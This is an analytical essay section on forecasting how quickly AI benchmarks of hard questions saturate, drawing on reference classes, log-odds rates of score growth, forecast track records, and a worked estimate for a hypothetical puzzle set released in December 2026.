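Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones, though they still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. If they are right, the intervals for published test sets underestimate how long a weakness in open-ended work will last.

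Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The experimenters gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The original papers' authors graded both of the agents' papers and rejected them.

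Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate. They also can't show that the gap is growing, which would require repeated tests like those Kapoor and colleagues plan to run regularly. But the design avoids a weakness of most benchmarks, because the graders knew the research question well and didn't need to reduce quality to a single right answer.

Tasks at work also differ from test questions because they often depend on other tasks and other people, and the goal may change along the way, as Lee points out. People may also disagree about whether the finished work was good. Such tasks are expensive to turn into a test. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI can complete, pays programmers at least $50 an hour to find out how long tasks take humans, so one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

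But failures at everyday work don't always last long either. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch AI's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 65% on average. In an earlier trial, AI had failed all the tasks that one Epoch AI researcher gave it, and he expected this to change by the end of the decade. The two trials used different tasks and scoring, so comparing them doesn't give a rate of progress, but it does suggest that failures at this kind of work can also become less common quickly.

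Results can also vary widely within technical work. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). Code is usually easier to check than research, so ease of verification alone doesn't predict which weaknesses remain.

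Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options and 31 that require models to write their own answers. This doesn't contradict Kapoor and colleagues, because a written answer can still have a clear standard of correctness, unlike a research idea, whose value may be disputed for years.

The objection therefore limits the use of the base rate but doesn't refute it. A published failure set has fixed questions with checkable answers, as earlier sets did, so the base rate applies to it. Weaknesses that appear only in long, loosely defined projects are a different class, and nobody has collected enough intervals to estimate how long they last.

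### How recent forecasts turned out

The opposite worry is that past intervals are too long, because progress has sped up. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, as did the general public. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the results were:

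| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by METR's measure | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| A solution to an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
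| Large effects on GDP and employment | none by now (most forecasters) | none so far |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most but still much too low. The last row is the main exception, and it fits the distinction Kapoor and colleagues draw. Forecasters underestimated progress on tasks with clear right answers, but most correctly predicted that the wider economy would change slowly.

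Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as small although it takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The curve that Epoch AI uses to relate a model's capability to its score shows why. On that curve, steady progress adds a steady amount to the log-odds of the score s:

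log-odds = ln( s / (1 − s) )

The log-odds rise by 0.71 between 2% and 4%, by 0.81 between 10% and 20%, and by only 0.20 between 10% and 12%. Many failure sets start with very low scores, where a gain of two percentage points, such as from 2% to 4%, may cover a large part of the distance to saturation.

Todd's record doesn't justify shortening every estimate. He scored his own predictions, made only a few, and missed several because of the same fast trend. Eighteen months of rapid progress can't show how long that pace will last, but they are a reason to adjust intervals from 2019 to 2022 before relying on them.

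### A worked forecast for a set released in December 2026

Suppose researchers release a set of 500 short text puzzles in December 2026. Each requires several steps of reasoning and has one correct answer that a program can check. People who haven't seen the answers score 95%, and the best frontier model scores 40%. The researchers didn't use that model to choose the puzzles.

Under the gap rule, the set saturates when a frontier model scores

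40 + 0.9 × (95 − 40) = 89.5%

The chance that this happens within 12 months depends on the choice of past cases. The first estimate is the share of similar sets that saturated within a year, but with so few cases the raw share can be 0% or 100%, which is far too confident. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If k of n sets saturated in time, the estimate becomes

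(k + 1) / (n + 2)

| Reference class | Saturated within 12 months | Corrected estimate | 95% interval for the raw share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: all ten sets in the survival curve | 2 of 10 | 25% | 3% to 56% |
| Recent: SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-2 and 3 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 7% to 93% |
| Matched by type, reasoning: BIG-Bench Hard and the three ARC-AGI sets | 2 of 4 | 50% | 7% to 93% |

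The broad class has the most cases, but several come from years when progress was slower. The recent class fits the present pace better, though half of its sets depend heavily on knowledge. The matched class has the same type of failure as the new one, but three of its four sets come from one series. Only ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 are both recent and matched. Both saturated within a year, which gives a corrected estimate of 75% that a new set would do the same, but two sets from the same organisation are very little evidence.

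The speed at which scores rose on recent tests provides a second estimate. Going from 40% to 89.5% adds about 2.5 to the log-odds. At the pace of four recent tests, that would take between 6 and 29 months:

| Test | Rise in the best score | Log-odds gained per year | Time for the new set at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 42.7% to 74.0% in 15 months | 1.1 | 29 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 8.0% to 56.8% in 15 months | 2.2 | 14 months |
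| FrontierMath | 40% to 94% in about 9 months | 4.2 | 7 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% to 69.2% in 10 months | 4.9 | 6 months |

Scores rose fast enough to suggest saturation within a year on the two tests that depend most on reasoning, but not on the two that depend more on knowledge. These rates are rough because corrections to FrontierMath raised its scores, ARC-AGI-2 scores started close to noise, and label errors slowed the rise on Humanity's Last Exam.

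These results support a forecast of about 55% for the puzzle set, slightly above the figures for the recent and matched classes. That number is a judgement, and anything from 40% to 70% would be easy to defend. For a set of obscure facts tested without web search, the matched class would be SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Neither is known to have saturated within 12 months, so the corrected estimate is 25%.

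Several details could shift the forecast considerably:

- **The starting score.** From 80%, the four paces would lead to saturation in 3 to 14 months. From 5%, they would take 12 to 53 months.
- **The methods already tried.** The estimate should rise if the makers only tested direct answers or used a harness that discards a model's reasoning. On BIG-Bench Hard, a different prompt was enough to beat the average human rater on most tasks.
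- **The way the makers chose the puzzles.** If the 40% were the score of a model that had helped to filter them, or if the puzzles had entered after a single slip, some of the remaining gap could close without any progress.
- **The quality of the answers.** A human score of 95% is reassuring, because people could hardly reach it if many official answers were wrong. If the only human check came from the puzzles' own writers, the set might contain enough errors to keep every model below 89.5%.
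- **Early results from other models.** If a model from another developer scored 70% in the first month, saturation within a year would become much more likely.

The forecast also assumes that someone tests the best models and publishes the results. If the chance of that is 80%, the probability of a published score above the threshold falls from 55% to 44%. The 55% figure is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to use a model, and the 44% figure is for someone betting on a public leaderboard.

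Both numbers are about the set's lifespan. The weakness behind it will probably last longer, because models could saturate these 500 puzzles and still fail at harder or differently constructed ones. The weakness lasted more than 12 months after the first release in all three series with successors, which gives a corrected estimate of 20% for the chance that it disappears within that time. That estimate is probably too low, since those series exist because the weakness survived. The chance that the weakness disappears by December 2027 is therefore probably between 20% and 55%, or lower if it also affects open-ended work that no program can mark.
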